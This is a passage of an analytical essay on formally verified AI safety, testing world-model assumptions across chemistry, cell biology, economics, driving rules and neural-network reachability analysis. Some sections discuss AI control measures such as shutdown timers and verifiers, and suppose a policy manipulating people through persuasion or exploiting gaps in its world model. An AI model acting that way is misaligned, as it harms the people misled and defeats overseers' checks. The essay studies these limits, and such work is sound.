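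On starting conditions, Dickson cited a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain that Google scientists completed in 2024. The sample contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections between neurons, and its map takes up 1.4 petabytes. The sample is roughly a millionth of a brain, so a map of the whole brain in the same detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

Omohundro and his co-authors had conceded part of this in a footnote. Even with perfect laws of physics, no one could determine whether a molecule is toxic without knowing the state of human cells. They proposed inferring such facts from observations, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty.

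A proof does not need the complete data that Dickson calls for. As with the altimeter, a range that contains the true value is enough, provided every state in that range leads to an acceptable outcome. This is hard to achieve with a wide range. A model that allows for every possible human body includes people with severe allergies or failing kidneys, so a verifier could clear very few substances as harmless to all of them.

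A practitioner of quantum-chemistry simulation objected to Kolly and Segerie's claim that the world model needs "only" quantum chemistry and the levels above. Simulations cannot reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor. Calculating the quantum behaviour of atomic nuclei in a cube of material one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and a 50 m³ room would hold 5 × 10²⁸ such cubes. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that nobody can simulate a whole room from the molecules up, and that each scale needs its own theory. The practitioner also worried that a very capable AI might design something that depends on a subtle effect which the usual approximations leave out.

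### Choosing systems that can be verified

Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points but replied that engineers don't have to verify whatever systems already exist, because they can design systems whose safety is provable. Similarly, programmers can easily write programs that provably stop, even though no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop.

He also pointed out that a proof does not have to follow a system's motion moment by moment. For example, a 1 kg weight on a frictionless spring of stiffness k = 100 N/m has constant energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², so its distance x from the resting position can never exceed √(2E/k). With half a joule of energy, this limit is 10 cm. The proof covers an unlimited period and requires no simulation.

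This reply works well for machines but much less well for their surroundings. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. To prove that it never triggers an unknown fault in somebody else's server, the programmer would need a model of that server that includes the fault. The human body poses the same problem, because nobody designed it to be easy to verify and nobody has a full description of it.

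### Derivations checked by computer

Omohundro also supports his view by noting that scientists in several fields have begun to write their theories in Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). One group has used Lean for chemical physics, including Langmuir's theory of how gas molecules stick to a surface.

The theory treats the surface as a collection of sites, of which a fraction θ is occupied. At pressure p, molecules land on free sites at a rate k₁p(1 − θ) and leave occupied ones at a rate k₂θ. When the two rates are equal, θ no longer changes:

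θ = Kp / (1 + Kp), where K = k₁/k₂

Lean can confirm that this formula follows from the two rates. It also requires the author to state conditions that textbooks often leave out, such as k₂ being nonzero. It cannot confirm that a real surface meets the theory's premises, such as all sites being alike.

Suppose half the sites have K = 10 per bar and the other half K = 0.1 per bar. At a pressure of 1 bar, molecules occupy 50% of the sites. A chemist who assumes all sites are alike would conclude from this measurement that K = 1 per bar. At 10 bar the formula then predicts 91% occupancy, but the true figure is 75%. The derivation and the measurement are both correct, so the error comes from the assumption that all sites are alike.

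A checked derivation is still useful because it rules out algebra mistakes and, when a prediction fails, gives the chemist a complete list of premises to examine. AI systems have become good at writing formal proofs, as Omohundro expected in 2024, so such derivations are getting easier to produce. But chemists still need laboratory work to find out whether a surface is uniform.

### From falling bodies to turbulent water

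The strength of each side's case depends on the physical system. The falling parcel and the braking car are the easiest kind. Stopping distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so a 1% error in speed causes an error of about 2% in the distance. Engineers can measure the few parameters involved, add a margin and get a theorem that is true and useful.

Contact between surfaces is harder to model because a tiny difference can lead to very different outcomes. A box on a 20° slope starts to slide if its coefficient of static friction is below tan 20° = 0.364. If an engineer has measured the coefficient as 0.36 ± 0.02, the box could stay put or slide. Friction is usually lower once the box moves. With a kinetic coefficient of 0.30, it slides 2.7 m in the first three seconds.

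A sound model must allow both outcomes, so the verifier cannot prove that the box stays where it is, even with more computing power. But the engineer can reduce the slope to 10°, where the box stays put as long as the coefficient of friction is above 0.18. Omohundro's reply is strongest in cases like this, where the friction is as uncertain as before but the uncertainty no longer affects the result.

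Turbulent fluids are even harder to model because they are chaotic, meaning that small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings.

Some properties of a chaotic system are easy to prove. Suppose a heater with a maximum power of 2 kW warms a tank holding 100 kg of water. In ten minutes it can supply at most 1.2 million joules. Heating 1 kg of water by 1 °C takes about 4,186 joules, so the average temperature can rise by at most 2.9 °C, however the water swirls. The proof assumes only that nothing else heats the tank. The bound does not apply to the thin layer of water beside the heater, which may be much hotter. If the danger is that this layer boils, the engineer needs a different bound or a thermometer in that layer.

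Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies to the objection that chaos makes accurate world models impossible. First, they argue that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. This is sensible, but the guarantee may then be too weak to use. Second, they argue that an AI system could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too.

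The second reply is less convincing. An AI system trying to cause harm needs only one plan that works, and it can correct the plan as events unfold. A verifier has to cover every course of events that the specification concerns, usually in advance, so the system can succeed with less knowledge of the world than the verifier needs.

### The energies of molecules

In chemistry, small errors in energy cause large errors in predicted reaction rates. A molecule must get over an energy barrier to react, and the reaction rate is proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the height of the barrier, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature RT is about 0.59 kcal/mol, so an error of ΔE kcal/mol in the barrier multiplies or divides the predicted rate by e^(ΔE/0.59).

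| Error in the barrier | Error in the rate |
|---|---|
| 0.49 kcal/mol | 2.3 times |
| 1 kcal/mol | 5.4 times |
| 1.64 kcal/mol | 16 times |
| 11.3 kcal/mol | about 190 million times |

Chemists call an error of 1 kcal/mol or less "chemical accuracy". Even an error this small can be too large for a safety proof. Suppose a model predicts that a reaction in a plant gives off 2 kW of heat. If the activation barrier is 1 kcal/mol lower than predicted, the reaction initially gives off almost 11 kW, which the cooling system must be able to remove.

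The standard way to calculate such energies is density functional theory (DFT). It works with the density of the electrons instead of following each one, which takes much less computation but requires an approximation. The error ranges from less than 1 to several kcal/mol, depending on the approximation and the reaction. Some errors are predictable. For decades, common versions of DFT underestimated the band gap of semiconductors, the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current. An engineer aware of this bias can treat the calculated gap as a lower limit, although that limit is based on experience and has not been proved.

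Machine-learned interatomic potentials need even less computing time. These models, usually neural networks, learn from DFT results to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. They are the most practical solution so far to the problem of computing time, but they can inherit any error in the DFT data and add errors of their own.

The added error is small in favourable cases, such as predicting the energy needed to twist a small molecule around one of its bonds. *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports average errors well below 1 kcal/mol on this task for all the models it compares, relative to a more computationally demanding version of DFT.

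A much larger test gave less reassuring results. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) applied a potential called AIMNet2 to 3.76 million molecules that were not in its training data. For about 40% of them, the predicted energy was off by more than 1.64 kcal/mol. These errors are for single arrangements of atoms. A barrier is the difference between two such energies, so part of the error may cancel, but this cannot be assumed for a new reaction.

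The usual way to identify bad predictions is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. This can miss errors because models that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Mehdi and colleagues tested four versions of AIMNet2 and found a weak rank correlation of 0.23 between disagreement and actual error. When they used disagreement to sort predictions into reliable and unreliable ones, with 1.64 kcal/mol as the dividing line, they were right 57.6% of the time. Calling every prediction reliable would have been right 60% of the time.

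The paper's own method, PROBE, trains a small classifier on the numbers that the potential computes internally for each atom. It classified 71.6% of the molecules correctly. With the strictest confidence threshold, it classified only 10.8% of the molecules but was right about 97.9% of those. The 100,000 predictions it rated most reliable had an average error of 0.49 kcal/mol, compared with 11.3 kcal/mol for the 100,000 it rated least reliable.

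Verdicts on whether a prediction is reliable are useful for deciding which calculations to repeat with a better method, but a proof needs a limit that the error never exceeds, or at least a bound on how often the error exceeds it. About one in fifty of even the most confident verdicts was wrong, and a prediction judged "reliable" may still be off by 1.64 kcal/mol.

The figures also come from molecules broadly similar to the training data. For unfamiliar molecules, Mehdi and colleagues cite a finding by Kurniawan and co-workers that disagreement between models can level off or even shrink as errors grow. A warning based on disagreement may therefore fail where the potential is least accurate. This matters particularly if an AI system uses the potential to search for new materials or reactions, because a search for the best predicted result tends to favour candidates that the potential overrates.

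For the plant, it is sensible to measure how much heat the reaction gives off under operating conditions and put the measured range into the world model. The verifier can then prove that the cooling is sufficient for every value in that range. Quantum chemistry helps the engineer decide which reactions to measure, but the proof does not depend on its accuracy. This method works for a plant with a known list of ingredients, but not for an AI system that is free to invent new substances, because nobody has measured their reactions.

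### Simulating a whole cell

The simulation that Dickson cited is out of date. It modelled JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that scientists stripped of most genes it didn't need to live and divide. The 2022 model described the chemistry of a full cell cycle, and the 20 minutes were the length of its three-dimensional version. In March 2026, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues simulated the complete cycle in three dimensions, including growth, DNA replication and cell division, in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*.

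The University of Illinois reported in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that simulating the cell's 105-minute cycle took six days on two graphics processors, one of which handled only the copying of the DNA. Across repeated runs, the simulated cycle differed from the real one by less than two minutes on average, which is remarkably close for a system with thousands of interacting kinds of molecule.

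The simulation is still far from what a proof about human health would need. It ran about 80 times slower than the real cell. Even if a human cell took no more computation than this bacterium, simulating every cell in a body at that speed would require 72 trillion graphics processors, not counting the interactions between cells.

Fitting also explains part of the good agreement. The researchers repeatedly refined the simulation after comparing it with experiments, and they used microscope images to constrain how the cell grows. This is good practice, but it makes the match in timing weak evidence about untested conditions, such as the presence of an unfamiliar chemical.

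The functions of about 15% of the genes in JCVI-syn3.0, a close relative with an even smaller genome, are unknown, according to *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*. Nearly all of these genes are essential, since the cell dies or grows much more slowly without them. A modeller can represent an unknown rate by a wide range of values, but setting a range for an unknown function is much harder.

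Modellers fill other gaps with numbers from other sources. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* builds on the 2026 model to study how the cell separates the two copies of its DNA. For simplicity, copying always starts five minutes into the cycle. It proceeds at 100 base pairs per second, a rate other researchers measured in a related species. The size and shape of the cell follow the average of 50 simulated runs.

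These are reasonable choices for studying a typical cell, but safety often depends on atypical ones. Fifty runs can easily miss a rare event, and averaging them may hide one that does occur.

Simulations that follow the motion of individual molecules are at an earlier stage. In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) wrote that such a simulation of the minimal cell was close. They proposed to reduce the computation needed by treating small groups of atoms as single particles. A 2026 model of this type, described in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, is only half as wide as the real cell and so has about an eighth of its volume. It includes only those small molecules from the cell for which suitable parameters were available.

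Dickson's conclusion about biology therefore still holds, although his example is out of date. Simulations of one very simple organism have improved quickly since 2022, but this progress has produced nothing close to a bound on what an arbitrary substance could do to a person.

A more modest option, in the spirit of Omohundro's reply, is for a laboratory to specify that its automated equipment makes only products on an approved list. A verifier can check this without a model of the human body, because the check requires only a model of how the equipment works. Toxicologists use experiments and clinical experience to judge whether the listed products are safe. The laboratory can't make anything new until people have examined it, and the proof doesn't cover what somebody might do with an approved product.

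## Modelling people, markets and institutions

Unlike checking laboratory equipment, verifying a policy that trades shares, advises patients or drives in traffic requires a model of society, because the outcome depends on how people respond. A reader of Kolly and Segerie's explanation of Dalrymple's plan asked whether the world model would have to cover human behaviour, economics and politics as well as the hard sciences. The reader expected that it would, and worried about the computation needed to simulate hundreds of millions of people.

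### Fine physics and coarse economics

Kolly replied that nobody should simulate millions of people. He described his answer as a "very simplified, probably wrong" model of what Dalrymple would say, so it is one co-author's reading of the plan. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The AI system must not hurt people, for example with weapons, by removing oxygen or by raising radiation levels.
2. A mathematical model of human boundaries turns this requirement into a specification.
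3. Such harms are physical, so the verifier needs detailed physics and chemistry to rule them out.
4. The policy acts only for a short time. Afterwards people judge the results and, if they are unhappy, change the specification, improve the world model or train another policy.
5. A coarser model of economics and politics is therefore enough.

Kolly added that he would remain a bit sceptical until he saw the model of human boundaries or a very convincing prototype.

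Dalrymple proposed defining boundaries as Markov blankets. A system's Markov blanket is the set of variables through which its inside and its surroundings affect each other, which for a person would be roughly the skin and the senses. Kolly and Segerie report his view that such a specification could cover deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the blanket. They also give his example of a physical limit that makes a detailed model unnecessary. As long as the sound stays below 80 decibels, we can know that a listener's hearing is safe without understanding music.

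The time limit comes from Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (August 2023), which proposes a "shutdown timer" instead of a shutdown button. Nothing that happens after the timer expires counts towards the system's score, so the system gains nothing by preparing for that period. Kolly and Segerie suggest a limit of about a week for a policy that makes high-level plans and a minute for the narrow agents that carry them out.

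### Harms that cross no boundary

Limiting a recording to 60 decibels prevents it from damaging anyone's hearing, but the recording could still persuade a diabetic to stop taking insulin. That harm depends on what the words mean to the listener, which a volume limit doesn't control.

A policy can harm people through prices or institutions, without any physical contact. If a policy manages a country's grain stores and holds back enough grain to double the price of food, a family that spent 40% of its income on food will need 80% for the same meals. If a policy handles benefit claims and wrongly rejects a tenth of them, some people will lose their homes.

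Dalrymple accepts part of this objection. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* he agrees that protecting boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that goods such as clean air and water would probably need their own specifications. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, a collection of his earlier statements, includes a proposal from August 2022 that also counts any shortfall in a citizen's basic access to natural resources. Such a specification could cover the grain stores, but only if the world model includes enough economics to predict who can afford food, which is a fair amount.

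Even for physical boundaries, what a system should protect depends on social facts. Dalrymple gives the example of a patient who consents to a surgeon cutting out a tumour. A system that protected every boundary would stop the operation, so the specification needs a variable for consent, and the world model must describe what counts as giving it.

The time limit also leaves later harm unchecked. A policy with a one-week horizon can sign a thirty-year contract or start a bank run on its sixth day, but the verifier checks only the states up to the end of the week. The limit removes an incentive to cause harm after that, though the policy can still cause it as a side effect of actions taken for other reasons.

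Dalrymple's condition for the timer is that the specification must be good enough that most people stay "physically and mentally intact". This is reasonable, since people who have been thoroughly misled cannot judge whether the last week went well. The specification therefore has to deal with persuasion. Kolly and Segerie mention "a very persuasive chatbot" as a large project that the people in charge might choose to carry out, and a coarse model of people would be useless for verifying it.

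The quantum-chemistry practitioner who doubted that anyone could model the physics had the opposite priorities. He thought the social part was more urgent, because the language models of 2023 were not very good at science but were already expert talkers.

### Leaving people unpredictable on purpose

Another of Dalrymple's reasons for keeping the model of people vague is to guard against manipulation. A commenter on his 2023 list asked how the plan would prevent an AI system from driving people "effectively insane" with propaganda, given that nobody can formally define a misleading argument. Dalrymple replied that the world model should be largely agnostic about human behaviour. Someone who built a detailed model of how the human nervous system responds to language could use it to obtain a policy that manipulates people, which he classed as misuse.

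Dalrymple proposes a specification that penalises the policy for making the world diverge from the course it would take if no powerful AI system acted. The model assigns no probabilities to human decisions, and the verifier assumes the worst case. He expects that the policy would then limit divergence in people's lives most effectively by leaving them alone.

This is a good argument about training, since a policy cannot learn which messages are persuasive from a model in which messages have no predictable effect, but it is less convincing as an argument about proof. If the model allows anyone to respond to any message in any way, a weather warning and a piece of propaganda have the same possible consequences. The verifier must reject both messages if those consequences include a harmful response, and it will accept both if the modeller has left harmful responses out.

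The policy may also have learned about persuasion elsewhere. In Kolly and Segerie's account, pretrained language models supply the first ideas for the policy, and their training data includes a great deal of persuasive text. The commenter also raised the problem of how to measure divergence when any useful action has countless small effects on people's lives.

### When people respond to the policy

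The world model defined earlier gives a set M(x, a) of possible next states for each state x and action a. This works for tyres, whose grip on the road does not depend on which program controls the brakes. But people learn what a policy tends to do and adapt to it, so the possible next states depend on the whole policy P as well as on the current action.

Suppose pedestrians step out in front of one car in 10,000 when humans drive. An engineer puts this figure into the model and proves that a cautious automated car is safe enough. Once pedestrians notice that these cars always stop, they may step out in front of one in 100. The original figure was correct, but only for cars driven by humans.

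The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made the classic version of this argument. Governments at the time used statistical models of the economy to compare policies. In Lucas's notation, such a model has the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

where y is the state of the economy, x contains the government's decisions, ε is a random shock and θ is a list of numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists put new values of x into the equation and kept θ the same. Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decision rules, which depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore changes θ.

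Household spending is one of his examples. Milton Friedman theorised that households base their spending on permanent income, roughly the steady income they expect in the long run, and largely ignore temporary ups and downs. Suppose they spend 90% of their permanent income, and that permanent and temporary differences each account for half the variation in income in past data. An economist who compares spending with income will find that each extra £1 of income goes with 45p of extra spending.

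The government now considers either a permanent tax cut of £1,000 a year or a single payment of £1,000. The tax cut would raise each household's spending by about £900 a year, while the single payment would hardly change it. The statistical model predicts a rise of £450 for both. It would still forecast well as long as income varied in the same way as before, which is why Lucas argued that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can evaluate a new policy. He also pointed out that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and rarely used data from before 1947, which would make little sense if θ were constant.

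How much θ changes is an empirical question. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated an economy in which people look ahead and the central bank changes its policy by about as much as the US Federal Reserve had in previous decades. He then fitted the simulated data with a simple model that ignored expectations, and its estimates changed very little when the policy changed.

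Rudebusch also gives a formula for one such estimate, which measures how strongly economic output depends on its level in the previous period. When the central bank switches from a weak to a strong response to inflation and output, the estimate falls from 0.92 to 0.88 if people look ahead a little, and from 0.65 to 0.37 if their decisions depend almost entirely on expectations.

These results show that a statistical model of the economy does not always fail as soon as policy changes. They are less reassuring about a learned policy, which may act quite unlike any government in the data. Training also searches for whatever works best in the model, including actions that work only because the simulated people fail to adapt.

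Many economists responded to Lucas by modelling people's preferences and the available technology, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed. This is an improvement, but the proof then depends on assumptions about what people want and how they form expectations, both of which are hard to measure.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a forecast can change behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Its example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to customers it considers likely to default, when the higher rate itself makes them more likely to default.

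Suppose that 5% of a bank's customers default when it charges no extra interest for risk, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the true rate. If the bank predicts a rate of p, the actual rate is

5% + 0.5p

The bank trains its first model on old data and predicts that 5% of customers will default. It raises interest rates accordingly, and 7.5% default. It retrains the model on the new data and predicts 7.5%, and the default rate rises to 8.75%. The next rounds give default rates of 9.4% and 9.7%, approaching 10%. At 10% the prediction is correct and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

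Suppose the specification requires the default rate to stay below 8%. In a world model built from the old data, the rate is always 5%, so the verifier approves the policy. The first retraining then pushes the true rate above the limit. A test at the end of the process would not reveal that the bank's own interest rates had caused half of the defaults, because the forecast of 10% would match the true rate.

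Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if small changes in the model change people's behaviour little enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In the example, each round of retraining halves the gap between the predicted default rate and 10%. If each extra percentage point in the prediction raised the true rate by 1.2 points instead, the predictions would keep rising until nearly everyone defaulted.

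Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge if the forecast is above 1,000 cars an hour. Only 400 cars an hour then cross it, compared with 1,600 if the forecast is lower, so every forecast is wrong. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that such jumps in behaviour occur whenever people act on a threshold, as when doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff. They call the assumption that predictions have weak and smooth effects "patently false in practice".

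They avoid the problem by choosing at random among several models. Some such mixture is always stable, meaning that no single model would have done better, on average, on the data the mixture produced. At the bridge, the forecaster could toss a coin each day to choose between forecasts of 1,000 and 1,001 cars an hour. Traffic would then average 1,000 cars an hour, and no fixed forecast would do noticeably better. But each day's forecast would still be wrong by about 600 cars, so this kind of stability is of little use when verification depends on knowing how many cars will come.

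Learning how people respond also takes repeated trials on real people. Farina and Perdomo show that, in difficult cases, finding a stable mixture takes a number of deployments roughly proportional to d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters in the model and ε is the permitted error. Ignoring constant factors, a model with 100 parameters and a permitted error of 0.001 needs about 700 deployments. A company that releases three versions a month would take about 19 years, and people's habits would probably change in the meantime.

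### Assuming limits instead of predicting behaviour

The main alternative is to assume limits on what people can do and make no prediction within those limits. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this nondeterministic approach for human behaviour, partly because a highly accurate model of a human would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

The best-developed example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). One rule gives the distance an automated car must keep from the car in front:

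d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at B or less.

Let both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating:

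- distance the rear car covers before it brakes: 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m
- distance it covers while braking from 21 m/s: 21² / 12 = 36.75 m
- distance the front car covers while braking: 20² / 16 = 25 m
- required distance: 10.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 m

The rear car is never slower than the front car in this scenario, so the gap is smallest once both have stopped. If the gap is not negative at that point, the cars have not collided. The proof does not depend on why or how often the driver in front brakes.

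The required distance depends heavily on the limit that the modeller chooses for the front car.

| Assumed limit on the front car's braking | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 13.7 m |
| 8 m/s² | 22 m |
| 10 m/s² | 27 m |
| None: it may stop instantly | 47 m |

The last row covers the case where the car in front runs into a stationary lorry. A following car that always stayed 47 m behind would be safe even then, but on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

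When a driver cuts in 10 m ahead, the automated car is suddenly too close, through no fault of its own. RSS specifies how the car must respond to a dangerous situation and aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident. Under the model's assumptions, no collisions would occur if every road user followed the rules. The RSS specification is weaker than "the car never collides", and probably has to be, since no policy can protect a car from everything other drivers might do.

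IEEE 2846, a standard for such assumptions published in 2022, identifies the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour by other road users that a safety model must consider, such as how fast they may travel, how hard they may brake and how long they may take to respond. It does not prescribe the values, so two manufacturers can both follow the standard and require quite different distances. Anyone comparing their guarantees needs to see the values each one chose.

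The limit on the front car's braking is safer to assume than some other limits because it has a physical basis. Drivers may change their habits once they know how automated cars behave, but they cannot brake harder than their tyres allow. The limit is therefore much less exposed to Lucas's objection than an estimate of how often they brake. An assumption that drivers will not cut in closer than 10 m has no physical basis, and they may well start doing so once they learn that automated cars always give way. A runtime monitor can check whether this assumption still holds.

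Markets have few useful physical limits. A bank's customers could all try to withdraw all their money on the same day. If the model allows this, the only policy that passes verification is to keep every deposit in cash, which would leave the bank unable to lend. To prove anything about an ordinary bank, the modeller must assume that no more than, say, 10% of deposits leave in a day. That limit depends on customers' confidence in the bank, which the policy's own decisions can destroy.

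### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how badly an assumed limit on human behaviour can fail. Boeing's safety assessment depended on this kind of assumption, although the crashes involved no learned policy or formal proof. The aircraft had a flight-control program, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically in response to a single sensor measuring the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. Boeing assumed that if MCAS did this by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds.

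In October 2018 and March 2019 the sensor gave false readings on two flights, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and 346 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by making the nose go down, but without the other alerts that a faulty sensor would trigger. On the real flights, the crews had to work out what was wrong while several warnings were active at once.

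Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

RSS assumes that the driver in front may brake as hard as the car can, whereas Boeing relied on the pilots to correct an error by its own software. The sensor failure that caused the error also made the pilots' task harder. A world model that treats the sensor failure and the pilots' response time as independent would miss this connection, even if four seconds were a fair estimate of that time in an otherwise normal flight.

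### Simulated populations

Some researchers try to predict behaviour by simulating a whole population. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) did this for taxation in *The AI Economist*. In their most complex simulations, agents gathered materials, traded and built houses, and a learned planner set the income tax. The agents used reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error which behaviour earned the most reward. The agents and the planner kept adapting to each other.

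This design answers Lucas's objection within the simulation, because the simulated people respond to the policy. They even learned to avoid tax, for example by alternating between high and low incomes. In a very simple economy, the planner found the tax policy that is optimal in economic theory. In more complex ones, it achieved a better balance of equality and productivity than the standard tax formulas that the researchers compared it with. The method can therefore find good policies for its simulated agents, but these results don't establish that the taxes would work in a real country, where taxpayers have families, habits and political opinions and can change the government.

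Language models offer more realistic simulated people. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), and had a language model answer survey questions from each transcript. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, the model would get 68% right, not 85%.

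A larger comparison gave weaker results. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies of real people and their simulated "digital twins". The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but so were those of generic characters based only on demographic facts such as age and sex. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. Detailed personal information did improve the correlation. The twins did worse on political questions than on social ones and were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

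Strategic situations are harder still to model. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets 20 extra units, so the best choice depends on what each player expects the other to expect. Nearly all the methods they tried failed to reproduce the distribution of people's choices, and the reasons varied unpredictably with details such as the language of the instructions.

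Newer models may do better on all of these tests, but a proof needs more than a good match on average. A policy may harm the people a simulation represents worst, and questionnaire answers are only indirect evidence of what people do when their money or health is at stake. A simulated population is more useful for finding counterexamples. If simulated taxpayers find a loophole, the modeller should check whether real ones could use it too, but a simulation in which no loophole is found is only weak evidence that real taxpayers won't find one.

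### From correctness to consistency

ARIA has lowered its ambitions for this kind of model. In the 2026 version of the agency's programme thesis, Ammann lists macroeconomics, epidemiology, ecology and climate among the areas where formal methods could help. The aim in these areas is to make scientific models easier to combine and audit, which she distinguishes from certifying AI systems to act on their own. She suggests that the target of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency" because the evidence is so varied and the causes so uncertain.

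A computer can check a model for consistency without any data about the world. For example, it can detect that one part of an economic model assumes prices rise by 2% a year while another assumes 4%, or that households spend £500 billion on goods for which firms receive only £480 billion. Large models built by many teams probably contain a lot of these contradictions. Removing them makes a model easier to criticise, because its remaining assumptions, even if wrong, fit together.

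But a consistent model can still be wrong about people. The bank's original model was consistent, yet it assumed a default rate of 5% whatever interest the bank charged. An economist could use such a model to explore the consequences of an assumption, and a government could weigh the result along with other advice. Using a policy to set interest rates automatically would require evidence of how borrowers respond, which consistency checks cannot provide.

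## Proving a neural-network policy safe for a fixed number of steps

The braking car was easy to verify because its policy gave one command that never changed. Most learned policies give a new command many times a second, and each command changes the state that the next one depends on. The most direct way to verify such a policy is to work out every state the system could be in at each step up to the horizon.

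### Reachable sets

The calculation begins with the set of starting states, X₀. X₁ contains every state the system can reach in one step from any state in X₀, under any disturbance the world model allows. X₂ is computed from X₁ in the same way, and so on up to X_N. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for N steps.

The exact sets often have complicated shapes, so a verifier replaces each one with a simpler set that contains it, such as a box. This is a sound abstraction, so the policy is safe if no box contains an unsafe state. If a box contains one, it may be a false alarm, and the verifier returns "unknown" unless it finds an actual run that ends in an unsafe state.

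### Bounding a single step

Suppose a drone is x metres to the right of its intended path. Ten times a second, its policy chooses a sideways velocity u = −ReLU(2x), and the wind adds a velocity w. The function ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. It is a standard component of neural networks, so this policy is a network with a single neuron. The next state is

x + 0.1(u + w)

The drone starts with x between 0 and 1, and the world model allows winds from −0.5 to 0.5 m/s. The specification is that x is at most 1 after the step.

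The simplest method gives each quantity its own interval:

1. x is in [0, 1], so 2x is in [0, 2] and u is in [−2, 0].
2. u + w is in [−2.5, 0.5].
3. 0.1(u + w) is in [−0.25, 0.05].
4. The next state is in [−0.25, 1.05].

This doesn't prove the specification, because 1.05 is greater than 1. But the figure of 1.05 comes from combining x = 1 with u = 0, which cannot happen because the policy commands −2 m/s when the drone is 1 m off its path.

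Tracking how u depends on x solves this problem. Since x is never negative here, u = −2x, and the next state is x + 0.1(−2x + w) = 0.8x + 0.1w. This lies in [−0.05, 0.85], which proves the specification.

If the wind can really reach 3 m/s, the drone can end up at 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.1 m. The formula shows that the policy is safe in winds of up to 2 m/s, but only measurements can show how strong the wind gets.

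### Neurons that may be on or off

In the second step, x lies between −0.05 and 0.85, so the neuron's input 2x lies between −0.1 and 1.7. The neuron may be on or off in this range, so no single straight line describes its output. Researchers call such a neuron unstable.

Linear bound propagation deals with this by enclosing the neuron's output between two straight lines. The upper line runs from (−0.1, 0) to (1.7, 1.7). The lower line can be αz, where z is the neuron's input and α is any slope from 0 to 1. All these slopes give valid bounds, but some bounds are tighter. With α = 0, the verifier can prove only that the drone is at most 0.90 m to the right after the second step, while with α = 1 it can prove a bound of 0.73 m, the true maximum. Modern verifiers search for good slopes.

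In a larger network, the verifier does this for every unstable neuron and combines the lines layer by layer. This produces two linear formulas in the starting state, and the network's output always lies between them. The method loses accuracy only at the nonlinear functions, because it handles the weighted sums between them exactly. It also runs well on graphics processors.

### Branch-and-bound

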